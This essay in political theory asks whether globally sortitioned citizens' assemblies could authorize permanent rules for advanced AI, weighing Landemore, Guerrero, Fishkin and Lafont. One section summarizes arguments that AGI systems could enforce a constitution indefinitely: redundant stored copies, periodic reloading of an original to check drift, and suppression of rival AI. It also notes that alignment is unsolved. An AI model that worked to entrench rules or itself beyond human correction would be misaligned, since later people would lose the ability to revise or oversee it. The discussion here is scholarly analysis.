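# Whether global citizens' assemblies could authorize permanent commitments

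## What a global citizens' assembly is and what authorizing something permanent means

A global citizens' assembly is a group of about a hundred ordinary people, drawn by lot from the world's population, who study a public question together and agree on recommendations. Organizers have convened two so far, one on climate and one on food, and both gave advice. Some political theorists and campaigners now want such an assembly to help govern artificial intelligence, where some choices may be very hard to undo. This raises the question of whether 100 people drawn by lot can bind the other eight billion to a rule for advanced AI that nobody will later be able to repeal.

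People who argue about this can mean quite different things by "approve" and by "permanent", so both words need pinning down first.

### Lotteries and the bodies they fill

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery. Organizers also call it a civic or democratic lottery. They usually use stratified selection, which sets quotas so that the group matches the population on specific traits such as age, sex and schooling. A mini-public is a group chosen by sortition to mirror a population and deliberate on a public question.

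A citizens' assembly is the best-known kind of mini-public. It usually has 50 to 200 members, who hear evidence over weeks and then agree on recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual from a research institute that promotes the method, cites an OECD database with 733 mini-publics on record by October 2023. In DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026), Rich Wilson, a co-founder of the global assembly, says there have been more than 7,000 formal citizens' assemblies in the past decade. The figures presumably differ because the OECD and Wilson count different things as assemblies.

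A deliberative poll is larger and quicker than a citizens' assembly. Its members discuss an issue briefly and answer a survey before and after, which shows how their opinions shift. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, describes a forum on this model. In 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, online and in small groups, to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Unlike a deliberative poll, an assembly produces a common text, which a government or a company could adopt as a rule.

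The first global assembly met online in 2021. Its 100 members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks considering how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively, according to an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. In the second, on food and climate, 105 people from 60 countries and territories deliberated for 42 hours in early 2026, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports 14 online sessions between 17 January and 14 March, while the Global Citizens' Assembly gives the length as seven weeks. In both assemblies, each member had a community host, a local organization that recruits, translates for and supports one member.

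### Four jobs, four mandates

A mandate is authority given to someone to decide or act on behalf of others. Politicians get theirs from voters, but nobody votes for assembly members drawn by lot. A glossary published by Curato and colleagues describes the members of the 2021 assembly as having "represented only themselves", while together they approximated a sample of humanity. Standing for a population by resembling it is called descriptive representation. Much of the dispute is about whether this resemblance can give an assembly the authority that a vote would, but how much authority it needs depends on what it is asked to do.

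An assembly needs very little authority to give advice. Its members answer a question put to them, and those in power decide what to do with the answer. The coalition behind the 2026 meeting gives its assemblies this role. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* describes members as developing recommendations for decision-makers. A mandate to advise gives the assembly permission to speak and may come with a promise that someone will listen. Civil society groups can grant that permission themselves, as they did in 2021.

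An assembly that proposes writes a text for others to accept or reject. The text has no force until a further body or electorate approves it, which is called ratification. The drafters still have considerable agenda control, which is the power to set the question, the options, the evidence and the order of decisions, but their mandate only entitles them to have their text voted on. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, an AI programme from the campaign group One Project, lists the referendum as the tool for ratifying what deliberation has produced. Landemore's plan reverses this order. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a concluding global assembly that could "ratify, amend or supersede" earlier drafts of a global constitution for AI, so the people drawn by lot would themselves be the ratifiers.

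One Project also wants an assembly that decides. Its proposed Global AI Assembly, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would let citizens chosen by lot set binding goals and red lines, and a technical body answerable to them would turn these into standards. A mandate to make binding decisions has to oblige even people who would have voted no to comply, and somebody has to carry the decisions out. One Project would leave most of the enforcement to existing governments and institutions, through controls on advanced chips, regulation and lawsuits.

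An assembly could also review what institutions have done. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, and to setting limits on emergency action in advance, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident quickly. Reviewers need access to the record and some way to hold officials to account, but they don't need the power to make rules. Permanence damages review more than an assembly's other roles, because an irreversible act can't be undone even if reviewers find it was wrong.

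Writers on assemblies also use "mandate" in two senses. Landemore says the machinery for national assemblies and referendums lacks "a mandate at the scale this moment demands", meaning standing, money and a commitment to act from public authorities. DemocracyNext hopes participants will find "common ground on a clear political mandate", meaning an instruction from the participants to the authorities. An assembly cannot pass on authority it never received, though it can give politicians cover for a decision or embarrass them.

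### Authorized, accepted, right

To authorize an act is to make it rightful for the people in whose name it is done. This differs from advising on the act or approving of it. A surgeon who operates without consent may choose the right operation, and the patient may be grateful afterwards, but the patient never authorized it. By contrast, a parliament can pass a hated and foolish tax with full authority.

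Much of the evidence that campaigners offer for assemblies is about public acceptance. The DemocracyNext guide cites a 2020 Pew survey in which an average of 77% of respondents across France, Germany, the UK and the US thought it important for governments to create citizens' assemblies. More strikingly, in a 2021 Sciences Po survey it cites of France, Germany, Italy and the UK, majorities of 55% to 71% wanted governments to be obliged to implement what assemblies recommend. But these are five rich countries, and liking the institution is not the same as consenting to whatever a particular assembly decides, let alone consenting on behalf of people elsewhere.

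Other arguments for assemblies appeal to their results, but good results may not be enough to give a body authority. Wilson writes in DeSmog that assemblies produce more effective policy and reduce polarization. Even if he is right, a committee of Nobel laureates might produce better policy still, and few people would conclude that it had the right to legislate for the world.

Acceptance can become something like authority if it lasts long enough, and Landemore relies on this. She compares her AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the constitution, but governments would invoke it and damage their reputations by flouting it. She grants that its first draft would rest on an unrepresentative part of humanity, but answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept those constitutions and corrected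 the exclusion. This reply is fair for a document that people can amend, but it seems to fail for a rule that nobody can repeal, because the people left out at the start could never make the correction.

### How permanent is permanent

A permanent commitment is a decision that is meant to last indefinitely and that later people could not reverse, or could reverse only with prohibitive difficulty. Few decisions fully fit this definition, though many partly do.

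An ordinary law is hardly permanent, since next year's majority can repeal it by the same procedure that passed it. Entrenching a rule makes it harder to change than an ordinary law. Amending the US Constitution, for example, normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and has happened 27 times. Some constitutions also contain clauses that cannot be amended. Germany's Basic Law prohibits any amendment to certain principles, including human dignity. Even so, such a clause lasts only as long as judges, officials and soldiers honour it, and a revolution or a new constitution can end it.

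A physically irreversible act stays in effect even if nobody continues to support it. For example, when a developer publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make it work, other people copy the file, and no later vote can retrieve those copies.

The last type is a rule that AI systems would enforce after the people who made it are gone. It would keep applying to new cases, as a constitutional clause does, and like the published file, it would not depend on later people's cooperation. No such rule exists yet, and the case for taking it seriously rests on an argument about why institutions have always decayed.

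### Why AI might make institutions last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make that argument at length in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that past institutions strayed from their original aims because their founders died and left only a few pages of writing, their successors had aims of their own, and rebels or foreign armies eventually attacked.

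The written constitution is the easiest part to improve on. It cannot answer a question that its drafters never imagined, but an AI system could spend a long time learning what the founders wanted and then judge new cases as they would have. The system is a digital file, so an institution can keep several copies, and the chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Running the system reliably also takes relatively little extra computation. One method runs each part of a calculation several times and carries the majority answer forward, so a calculation of *w* steps takes on the order of *w* log *w* steps. All this assumes that errors occur independently. A fire or a meteor could destroy many copies at once, so they have to be kept in many places.

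The harder problem is that successors may have aims of their own. AI systems could take over all the tasks that keep an institution going, but only if their makers can reliably set the systems' aims. This is the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. A system might also drift from its original values as it learns. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes starting a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard case arises, giving it the information it needs, and letting it decide. An institution that already dominated the world militarily and economically could protect itself from rebels and armies by building so many loyal AI systems that no rival could get started.

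The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes how this could work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power would give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and the means to do so, including the ability to stop anyone from building military or police AI that is not loyal to the constitution. The dominant power would store copies of the AGI in several locations and periodically reload the original to check later versions. Even without a world government, two countries could bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely, provided that each could verify what the other's military and police systems were built to obey.

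How much of this to believe is a matter of judgment. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses what is feasible much more than what is likely. It expresses the most confidence that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because such a civilization could stagnate, and less confidence that anyone could exclude every source of drift in the values of AI systems. But if it is even possible for a rule to last that long, the people approving it need to know whether they have the standing to do so.

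Lock-in usually means that values or institutions persist because nobody can change them. Forethought objects that this definition leaves out an important case, in which the people or machines in charge could change the rule but never will. For example, an assembly might approve a charter that has a workable amendment clause but whose guardians are designed never to want an amendment. MacAskill also describes how a short commitment can grow into a long one. Leaders who are secure in power for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty. So an assembly that approves a temporary arrangement may be approving one that lasts longer than it intended.

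### What might be made permanent, and four views of who may do it

A ban on a class of systems is the most obvious candidate for a permanent commitment. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction as an example of a goal that AI could preserve, and the same methods could enforce a ban on AI systems above some level of capability.

A charter of rights for humans or for AI systems is another example of a permanent commitment. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. If a charter gave digital beings the vote, they would soon cast nearly all the ballots, including in any vote on repealing the charter.

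The division of resources in space could also be permanent. Forethought reasons that if star systems prove much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds them at the start could hold them indefinitely. The rule for sharing them out, whether first come first served, an auction or something more principled, would then settle who owns nearly everything. MacAskill thinks that we lack the wisdom to settle AI rights or the use of space now, and he would have new commitments of this kind lapse unless someone renews them.

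The best-known proposals for assemblies on AI are more modest. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Landemore (2026) calls for an assembly representative of humanity to help slow the development of the most powerful systems. A later assembly can change that pace. Asking such a body for a permanent rule goes further, and there are four main positions on whether anyone should do so.

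One view is that a fair lottery gives everybody the same chance of a seat, so a random sample's decision can count as humanity's own. Critics such as the philosopher Cristina Lafont reply that a sample cannot bind the people it left out, because they would have to obey a decision without having been persuaded of it and without control over those who made it, which she calls blind deference. A third view is that the assembly may write the proposal but others, such as voters or parliaments, must ratify it. A fourth is that no present body may bind all later ones, so it hardly matters who sits in the assembly or who ratifies its work.

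## The case that a random sample can speak for humanity

Classical Athens filled its Council of 500 and most of its other offices by lot, and Aristotle associated the lottery with democracy and election with oligarchy. Modern defenders of sortition argue that lotteries are fairer than elections, that a random sample shows what everybody would think after proper reflection, that diverse groups reason well, and that every alternative is worse. Most of them had ordinary legislation or advice in mind, so how far their arguments apply to permanent rules is a separate question.

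### An equal chance of office

In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that elections give everyone a vote but only some people a realistic prospect of power. Voters pick candidates who stand out, and standing out usually takes money, connections or unusual confidence. Her *Politics Without Politicians* (2026) adds that elections shut out the shy, who would never run for anything. According to democracy.community's *A Book of Democratic Briliance and Deliberative Myopia*, a review of that book, she draws on the French philosopher Bernard Manin, who pointed out that the founders of modern representative government did not think they were creating democracies at all. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

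1. In a democracy, people should have an equal opportunity to hold power, as well as an equal say in who holds it.
2. Elections favour people with wealth, status or confidence, so they do not give everyone that opportunity.
3. A lottery among the whole population does.
4. So a body chosen by lottery represents the population more democratically than an elected one.

In *Lottocracy* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that elections fail because voters know too little about complicated policy to hold politicians to account, which leaves politicians free to serve powerful interests. He would replace the all-purpose legislature with many single-issue ones, such as one for health and one for agriculture. Each would have several hundred members, chosen by lot for staggered three-year terms, who would hear experts, consult the public and then pass laws. Because members would not need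 campaign money, they would not owe donors anything.

One objection is that a lottery leaves nearly everybody out. Landemore replies that citizens would have a high chance of serving in some local or national assembly during their lifetimes, which would give them more agency than voters have now. The democracy.community reviewer, who recently organized an assembly in Southern California, finds this overstated even for a single country. The reply does not work for a global assembly, because with 100 seats and eight billion people, each person's chance of selection would be 1 in 80 million. A new assembly every year for 60 years would raise that chance to about 1 in 1.3 million. Giving each person a 50% chance of serving once in those 60 years would require about 67 million seats a year.

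A defender can answer that fairness requires equal chances of selection, however small, and that one vote in a world election would hardly count for more. This seems right, but it shows only that a lottery is a fair way to fill a post, not that the post should exist. Suppose some residents of a street hold a lottery to decide who may repaint all the houses. Every household has the same chance of winning, but no household has to let its house be repainted unless it agreed to the lottery or has some other reason to accept the result.

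Landemore's *Open Democracy* distinguishes between whether representatives are democratic and whether they are legitimate. They are democratic if everyone has equal access to the position. To be legitimate, they also need authorization, which a majority could give by voting to approve selection by lottery. A country can hold that vote, but nobody has ever organized a worldwide one.

### What people would think if they had the time

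James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, criticizes ordinary polls for recording people's opinions on questions most of them have thought little about. In a deliberative poll, participants answer the questions again after receiving balanced information and a chance to question experts.

1. What a public would conclude under good conditions deserves more weight than its offhand opinions.
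2. A random sample under those conditions changes its mind in roughly the way the whole public would.
3. So the sample's considered opinion shows what the public's would be, and deserves that greater weight.

Researchers can partly test the claim about how samples behave, unlike most claims in political philosophy. In America in One Room, a deliberative poll that Fishkin and his colleagues ran in 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing issues such as immigration and health care. Among the Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to come legally fell from 79% to 40%. A control group that stayed home showed no comparable change, so the event probably caused the shift.

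But it is hard to say which of the two figures is the opinion of Republican voters. The millions who stayed at home had not heard the arguments. If Congress had legislated based on the 40%, most of them would have had to obey a law they opposed, for reasons nobody had given them. Lafont's objection to blind deference is about this situation. Fishkin himself claims only that the result has recommending force, meaning it gives the public and its leaders a reason to reconsider.

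A more modest argument also uses the counterfactual. De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, in *The Global Climate Assembly*, a 2025 study of the 2021 assembly, cite the political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren, who think a mini-public can influence the public if people see its members as similar to themselves but better informed. A voter with no time to study a subject can decide to trust such a group, much as people trust a friend who has read up on mortgages. This trust is voluntary, and it depends on people having heard of the assembly. De Pryck and colleagues expect that awareness to be especially hard to achieve globally, because there is no common language or shared mass media.

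Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis on sortition and deliberation, and argues for studying the enduring publics that shape collective behaviour instead. The objection is stronger when a rule is meant to last. A sample that meets in 2026 can model what people would think in 2026, given the evidence then available, but not what they would think after living under the rule for thirty years.

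### Whether mixed groups reason better

Landemore also thinks that large and varied groups tend to get things right. She credits cognitive diversity, meaning variety in how people see and solve problems. Nobody knows in advance which perspective a new problem will need, so she would select members at random from the whole population.

1. On a hard problem, a group with many ways of thinking can outperform a group of the best individuals, who tend to think alike.
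2. A random sample of humanity contains more ways of thinking than a parliament, a company board or a panel of experts.
3. So on hard problems, a random sample will often decide better than those bodies.

The formal support comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They simulated a search for the highest number on a circle of 2,000 positions, each holding a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had a rule made of three different numbers between 1 and 12. A solver with the rule 3, 7, 10 looks three places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same for seven places and ten, and repeats until none of the three steps helps. In a group, the next solver takes over where the last one got stuck. Ten solvers picked at random reached an average value of about 94.5, while the ten with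 the best individual scores reached about 92.6. The best solvers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that rests on several assumptions. All solvers agree on how good each solution is, and none ever moves to a worse one. No solver can find the best solution from every starting point, but for any solution short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it. Exactly one type of solver has the highest average score.

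The proof compares two groups of the same size. The first is chosen at random and is large enough that it almost certainly includes every type of solver, and a group with every type always reaches the best solution. The second consists of the top scorers from a far larger pool. That pool contains so many copies of the best type that the top scorers are all copies of it. Together they do no better than one of them alone, and by assumption one alone sometimes fails, so the random group does better.

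In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this argument. She found a gap in the theorem's wording, which an extra assumption repairs, but her main complaint was that the result is trivial, because its assumptions guarantee that the random group succeeds and that the "best" group consists of clones. On her account, we can therefore learn little from the theorem about real committees. She argued that the simulation illustrates the familiar fact that randomness can help a search escape from dead ends.

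Thompson seems right about the theorem, which in effect compares a group of everybody with copies of one person. The simulation is more interesting because its ten best solvers were similar but not identical. But Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Democracy* (2019) that the simulation's result depends on how random the problem is. On Hong and Page's circle, the value at one position doesn't help predict the next one, so solvers can't develop expertise. When neighbouring values are related, skill carries over from one problem to another, and groups of the best solvers can outperform randomly chosen ones.

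The assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution causes more trouble for a global assembly. Engineers repairing a bridge mostly agree on this, but people deciding whether digital minds should have votes disagree about what a good outcome would be. Xiyue thinks assemblies are better at articulating values than at diagnosing technical failures. If that is right, the theorem applies to the kind of question that assemblies are worse at. Moreover, the group in Hong and Page's model does well because it can always move to a better solution when a member finds one. A permanent rule would end that search at whatever solution the group had reached.

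The ordinary observation that people from different places notice different things still holds. A fisherman from Senegal may raise a problem that would not occur to anybody in San Francisco. That is a good reason to include him in the assembly, though a consultation could also draw on what he knows.

### Who would decide otherwise

Campaigners for an AI assembly lean most heavily on a comparison:

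1. Somebody will set the rules for advanced AI.
2. The realistic candidates are governments (many of them autocratic), AI companies, and experts who nominate themselves.
3. A random sample would represent humanity better than any of these.
4. So among the available candidates, it has the best claim to speak for humanity.

The case against letting AI companies set the rules is easy to make. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, cites reporting on Meta's internal guidelines as evidence that a few people often decide in private how AI systems behave. Landemore makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, where a small internal team produced the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, with input from some outside experts and from Claude itself. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that people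 who live with these systems have no say in the rules and no way to leave. It proposes an alternative in which every error can be reversed, so its argument presumably also counts against a permanent rule made by anyone else.

Experts have a better claim to knowledge, but they have hardly any claim to represent people. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI. Landemore points out that the statement mentions society only as a beneficiary. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* notes that most signatories of an expert letter from Stanford that month came from American and European institutions.

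Governments are the hardest to dismiss, because some of them have a mandate from voters. But the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, estimated in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 72% of the world's people live in autocracies. Elected governments can also depart from what their own voters want. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, while the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. The polls differed in their wording, and an elected government need not follow a poll. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) gives structural reasons why existing institutions struggle with AI, including the pace of change and developers' ability to exploit differences between countries' laws.

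*Toward a Deliberative Global Citizens' Assembly* (2011), by John Dryzek, André Bächtiger and Karolina Milewicz, gives reasons for preferring a citizens' assembly to an elected world parliament. As De Pryck and colleagues summarize them, the United States might not accept a challenge to its own democratic institutions, and China might see global elections as a threat to its sovereignty. Nobody knows which electoral system would suit so many political cultures. Even a parliament of 1,000 members would have only one for every eight million people, so voters could hardly hold their representatives to account, and the members would probably compete for national advantage. If members were chosen by lottery, no single-party state would have to allow competing candidates, and the assembly would look less like a rival to Congress. Its members would owe nothing to a national electorate, so they might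 find it easier to think about everyone's interests.

If there is going to be a global body, these are good reasons to choose its members by lot. But such a body appeals partly because it would threaten nobody. The American and Chinese governments might tolerate an assembly that gives advice, but one that could overrule them would face most of the objections to a world parliament.

Dryzek's later proposal was also advisory. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Genome Editing*, which he and a large group of colleagues published in *Science* in 2020, proposed a global assembly of at least 100 people, without professional or activist ties to the field, to deliberate on principles for the technology. Genome editing closely parallels the AI case because a change to an embryo's DNA can pass to descendants who never agreed to it. Even so, the group wanted the assembly to inform those who make the rules.

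### A witness both sides could believe

In a September 2026 essay, Landemore and Tang give an assembly a more specific job. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow how fast their models improve, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang think such agreement is not enough, because the companies are caught in a race with each other inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials cite the race with China to defend the race between companies.

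They argue that both races resemble what game theorists call a stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, a party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, and they chase hares only when they stop trusting each other.

A hypothetical example shows how much trust this takes. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and staying at a post is worth nothing if any other hunter leaves. A hunter should stay if the chance that all the others will stay is above three quarters. With one partner who is 95% reliable, the hunter should stay. With six such partners acting independently, the chance that all of them stay is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%, so the hunter should leave. The hunt collapses because the group is larger, even though nobody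 has become greedier or less reliable.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting even when certain that the others will cooperate. If the hare were worth 5 instead of 3, the hunters would leave their posts however much they trusted each other. Landemore and Tang's case depends on trust being able to solve the AI race, which requires each side to value a shared slowdown above a temporary lead. They argue that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Anyone who takes the danger seriously has reason to agree, but some of the players may not. Hendrix reports that President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which sounds as if he values a lead more than a shared slowdown.

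If the AI race is a stag hunt, the players need assurance more than coercion, and Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a step toward verification by promising outside evaluators employee-level access, so the evaluators could report whether a company is keeping to its pace. But the companies would engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which gives a rival company little reason to trust the arrangement, and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

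This kind of independence is valuable because people drawn by lot have no lead to protect, but it may not make them credible to the Chinese and US governments. A hundred laypeople cannot inspect a training run, so they would have to rely on the same evaluators. They could add only a judgment about whether the thresholds were reasonable and the evaluators believable. A government that disliked their verdict could dismiss it by saying that a foreign foundation had paid for the meeting.

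The proposal also needs much less authority than it might appear to, and the argument for it does not require a rule that nobody can repeal. Parties that distrust each other must have an arbiter whose observations they all trust, but the arbiter does not need the power to change the rules. Assurance also has to be renewed from month to month, because each party keeps cooperating only while it believes the others are still doing so.

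### From representing people to binding them

To show that a random sample may bind anyone, all these arguments must also assume that a body which represents people well enough may oblige them to comply. The jury looks like the best evidence for this assumption, but it doesn't establish it. Twelve people drawn by lot can send a stranger to prison, and most of us think he has to go. The lottery makes them impartial, but their power comes from a legal system that already has authority over the defendant. They decide one case under laws that others made, and a court can hear an appeal.

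Landemore's own proposals also draw authority from outside the assembly. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), the authority to commission a global AI assembly would come from the United Nations, as the most likely source of legitimacy in world politics. This is sensible, but the UN has little binding authority to pass on. On most matters the General Assembly can only make recommendations to its members. The Security Council can bind them, but each of its five permanent members has a veto.

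The comparison with governments, companies and experts probably comes closest to filling the gap. If somebody has to decide and no candidate has everyone's consent, the least bad candidate may be entitled to do it. People accept something like this when a passenger takes charge after a shipwreck. But the entitlement lasts only as long as the emergency and covers only what can't wait. It would cover a permanent rule only if the need were so urgent that a temporary one would not do. That could happen if, for instance, a company were about to publish a dangerous model that nobody could recall, since doing nothing would then be irreversible too. Even then, a temporary ban on publication would usually keep both options open.

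Guerrero claims the most power for people drawn by lot. His legislatures would make binding laws, but only for a political community that had adopted the system, and later members could repeal those laws. In *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore proposes a legislature drawn by lot that would send its proposals to a referendum of the whole population, so its laws would bind people only after they had voted on them. Her global proposals are milder. The AI constitution she outlined in August 2026 would rely on reputation and on penalties for staying out, such as exclusion from joint safety research and from preferential supplies of chips. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) objects to leaving decisions on AI solely to officials, experts and companies, but her objection allows all three to keep a share in those decisions. Fishkin and Dryzek claim only influence for people drawn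 by lot.

None of these authors claims that an assembly could bind people permanently. Landemore and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they wanted a global assembly to draw up a universal bill of rights. Countries usually entrench their bills of rights, but Landemore and colleagues did not ask for one that nobody could amend. The equality argument even counts against permanent commitments. Athenians took turns in office, and a lottery treats people as equals partly because there will be another draw. If one assembly settles a question permanently, people in later draws will have an equal chance of a seat but no chance to decide that question.

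## The case that a random sample cannot bind the people it left out

Cristina Lafont agrees with defenders of sortition that mini-publics deliberate well and resemble the population more closely than a parliament or a court does, but she denies that this entitles them to decide for everybody else. Her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) builds on a 2015 article whose abstract appears in *Lafont (2020)*, a post about her work on the blog Equality by Lot. According to the abstract, using mini-publics widely to shape policy would make a democracy less legitimate as a whole. She had national politics and ordinary, repealable decisions in mind, so applying her argument to a permanent global rule requires some further argument.

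### The mirror and the filter

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that nobody can rely on both of the reasons people give for letting a mini-public decide. The first reason is that its members have studied the question, so deliberation has filtered out ignorance and prejudice. The second is that its members mirror the population.

If an assembly's authority comes from deliberation that filters public opinion, organizers should want whichever group decides best, and that group is very unlikely to always be a representative sample of the public. Experts might decide better, and so might a sample that excludes the people most likely to be biased, which is roughly how courts pick juries. And if unfiltered public opinion deserves so little weight, it is hard to see why the public should vote in elections, which have no deliberative filter.

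The members of a representative sample are plausibly "like us" in that they are ordinary people with no hidden agenda. But for an outsider to accept their decision as her own because they resemble her, they would also have to share her values and aims, and they can't share everyone's. Lafont points out that somebody who trusts Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. If a sample splits 65 to 35 after both sides have heard the same evidence and deliberated for the same time, an outsider can't tell from the result alone which side she would have joined. She could read the arguments to find out, but then she would be trusting her own judgment rather than the assembly's.

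Deliberation also makes participants less like the public they were drawn from, as it did with the Republicans who met in Dallas. In a deliberative poll in Japan in 2011, participants' support for a pension system based on private investment fell from 69% to 29%. Lafont calls it usurpation when such a group claims to speak as the people. She thinks we are more likely to miss this usurpation than a politician's, because the group's members did resemble the public at the start.

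### When deference is blind

Lafont does not object to delegation as such. In Lafont (2020), *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to her critics, she calls deference blind when people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with enough information and thought. By this definition, a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about pensions and follows a union that shares her aims does not.

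On this definition, deference can be blind even if the people deciding are probably right. For example, a majority might approve gene editing in human embryos, and a citizen might accept the decision because she thinks majorities usually get things right. She doesn't know whether they approved it because the risks are small or because the benefits to many outweigh the harm to a few, and these reasons would commit her to different views on other questions. Lafont thinks she can obey the decision but can't make it her own. According to the summary of her book in *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, Lafont makes the same complaint about deferring to experts and to majorities of voters.

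Fishkin answers that a government has to listen to some version of public opinion, and that nobody would prefer a jury's verdict from before the trial to the one after it. But this doesn't show that the public must obey a deliberative poll. In the Japanese case nobody had to, and the government remained responsible for whatever it did about pensions.

A more damaging reply uses Lafont's own definition. Lafont writes that outsiders have no more reason to think they share the values of a sample's majority than those of its minority. That seems wrong for an outsider who has no idea which side she would have joined. If the sample is accurate and splits 65 to 35, about 65% of the public would have joined the majority after deliberating, so she probably would have too. The philosopher Robert Goodin made a related point to Lafont, citing a 1969 proof that under certain conditions majority rule gives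 people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont concedes that someone who defers for this reason isn't deferring blindly, but adds that people care more about what is at stake when they lose than about how often they win. Some people also have good reason to expect to lose, such as members of a small religious minority when the question concerns their faith.

The argument about winning more often depends on a long series of decisions, in which people who lose one can win a later one. If a single decision is permanent and 35% of humanity would have rejected it even after full deliberation, 2.8 billion people lose with no later decision to win.

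It is also fair to object that every democracy makes outvoted people obey laws they reject. Lafont replies that in a constitutional democracy they can challenge the majority's verdict on their basic rights in court. If they lose, the judges owe them reasons, which they can attack in the next case. Any citizen can reopen the debate this way. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a commentary on her book, doubts that her ideal fits modern societies, where people disagree deeply about values and often know little about politics. Perhaps she does ask too much, but even somebody with a lower standard should want to keep the right to try again. That right is a large part of what makes losing tolerable, and a permanent rule takes it away.

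Lafont also makes a practical argument, in reply to the philosopher Philip Pettit. He imagined a country with lenient sentencing where a convict spared prison commits a horrific crime and politicians exploit the anger. He would put sentencing under a commission that partly represents ordinary citizens. Lafont answers that politicians could hardly bring back the death penalty in Europe, because most Europeans have come to reject it. Informing a commission while bypassing the public, she argues, would leave the public as easy to inflame as before and lead to backlash and resentment.

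*AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions that could survive public hostility indefinitely. Under such institutions, backlash would no longer threaten the rule, so Lafont's practical warning would no longer apply. Her moral objection would be stronger, however, because people whom nobody had persuaded would also be unable to resist.

### What Lafont would let assemblies do

Lafont wants mini-publics to help the public form its own opinions. A minority could use one to contest a settled majority view by showing that a fair sample came to support the minority's position after hearing the arguments. Campaigners could cite the finding in court, though the judges wouldn't have to follow it.

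She would also use mini-publics to expose governments that ignore their voters. Her example is background checks on gun sales, which she says 85% of Americans supported but the legislature failed to pass. If an informed sample agreed with the public, politicians could no longer say that voters didn't understand the problem.

The use of mini-publics most relevant to AI is alerting people to decisions they haven't heard of. Lafont's examples include gene editing, which may permanently alter the human genome, and trade agreements, which governments negotiate in secret and which are hard to reverse because so many countries are involved. She thinks mini-publics could do more for democracy in transnational processes like these than anywhere else. Their main task would be to identify pending decisions so important that the public has to know about and debate them.

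A global assembly on AI could warn the public about a proposed permanent rule by explaining what the rule would prevent and who would lose the power to change it. Such a warning is more useful when a decision is hard to reverse, because the public's only chance to object comes beforehand.

Fishkin worries that mini-publics without decision-making power would be mere talk. Lafont answers that social movements and political organizations already have some power and would use an assembly's findings in their campaigns. Her answer is more convincing within a country than globally, because there is no world legislature for a movement to lobby and no world election in which to punish anyone for ignoring the findings. Lafont doesn't rule out binding power entirely. In her 2017 article, she allows that a mini-public might share power with institutions such as courts, which voters don't directly control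 anyway.

### Nobody chose them and nobody can remove them

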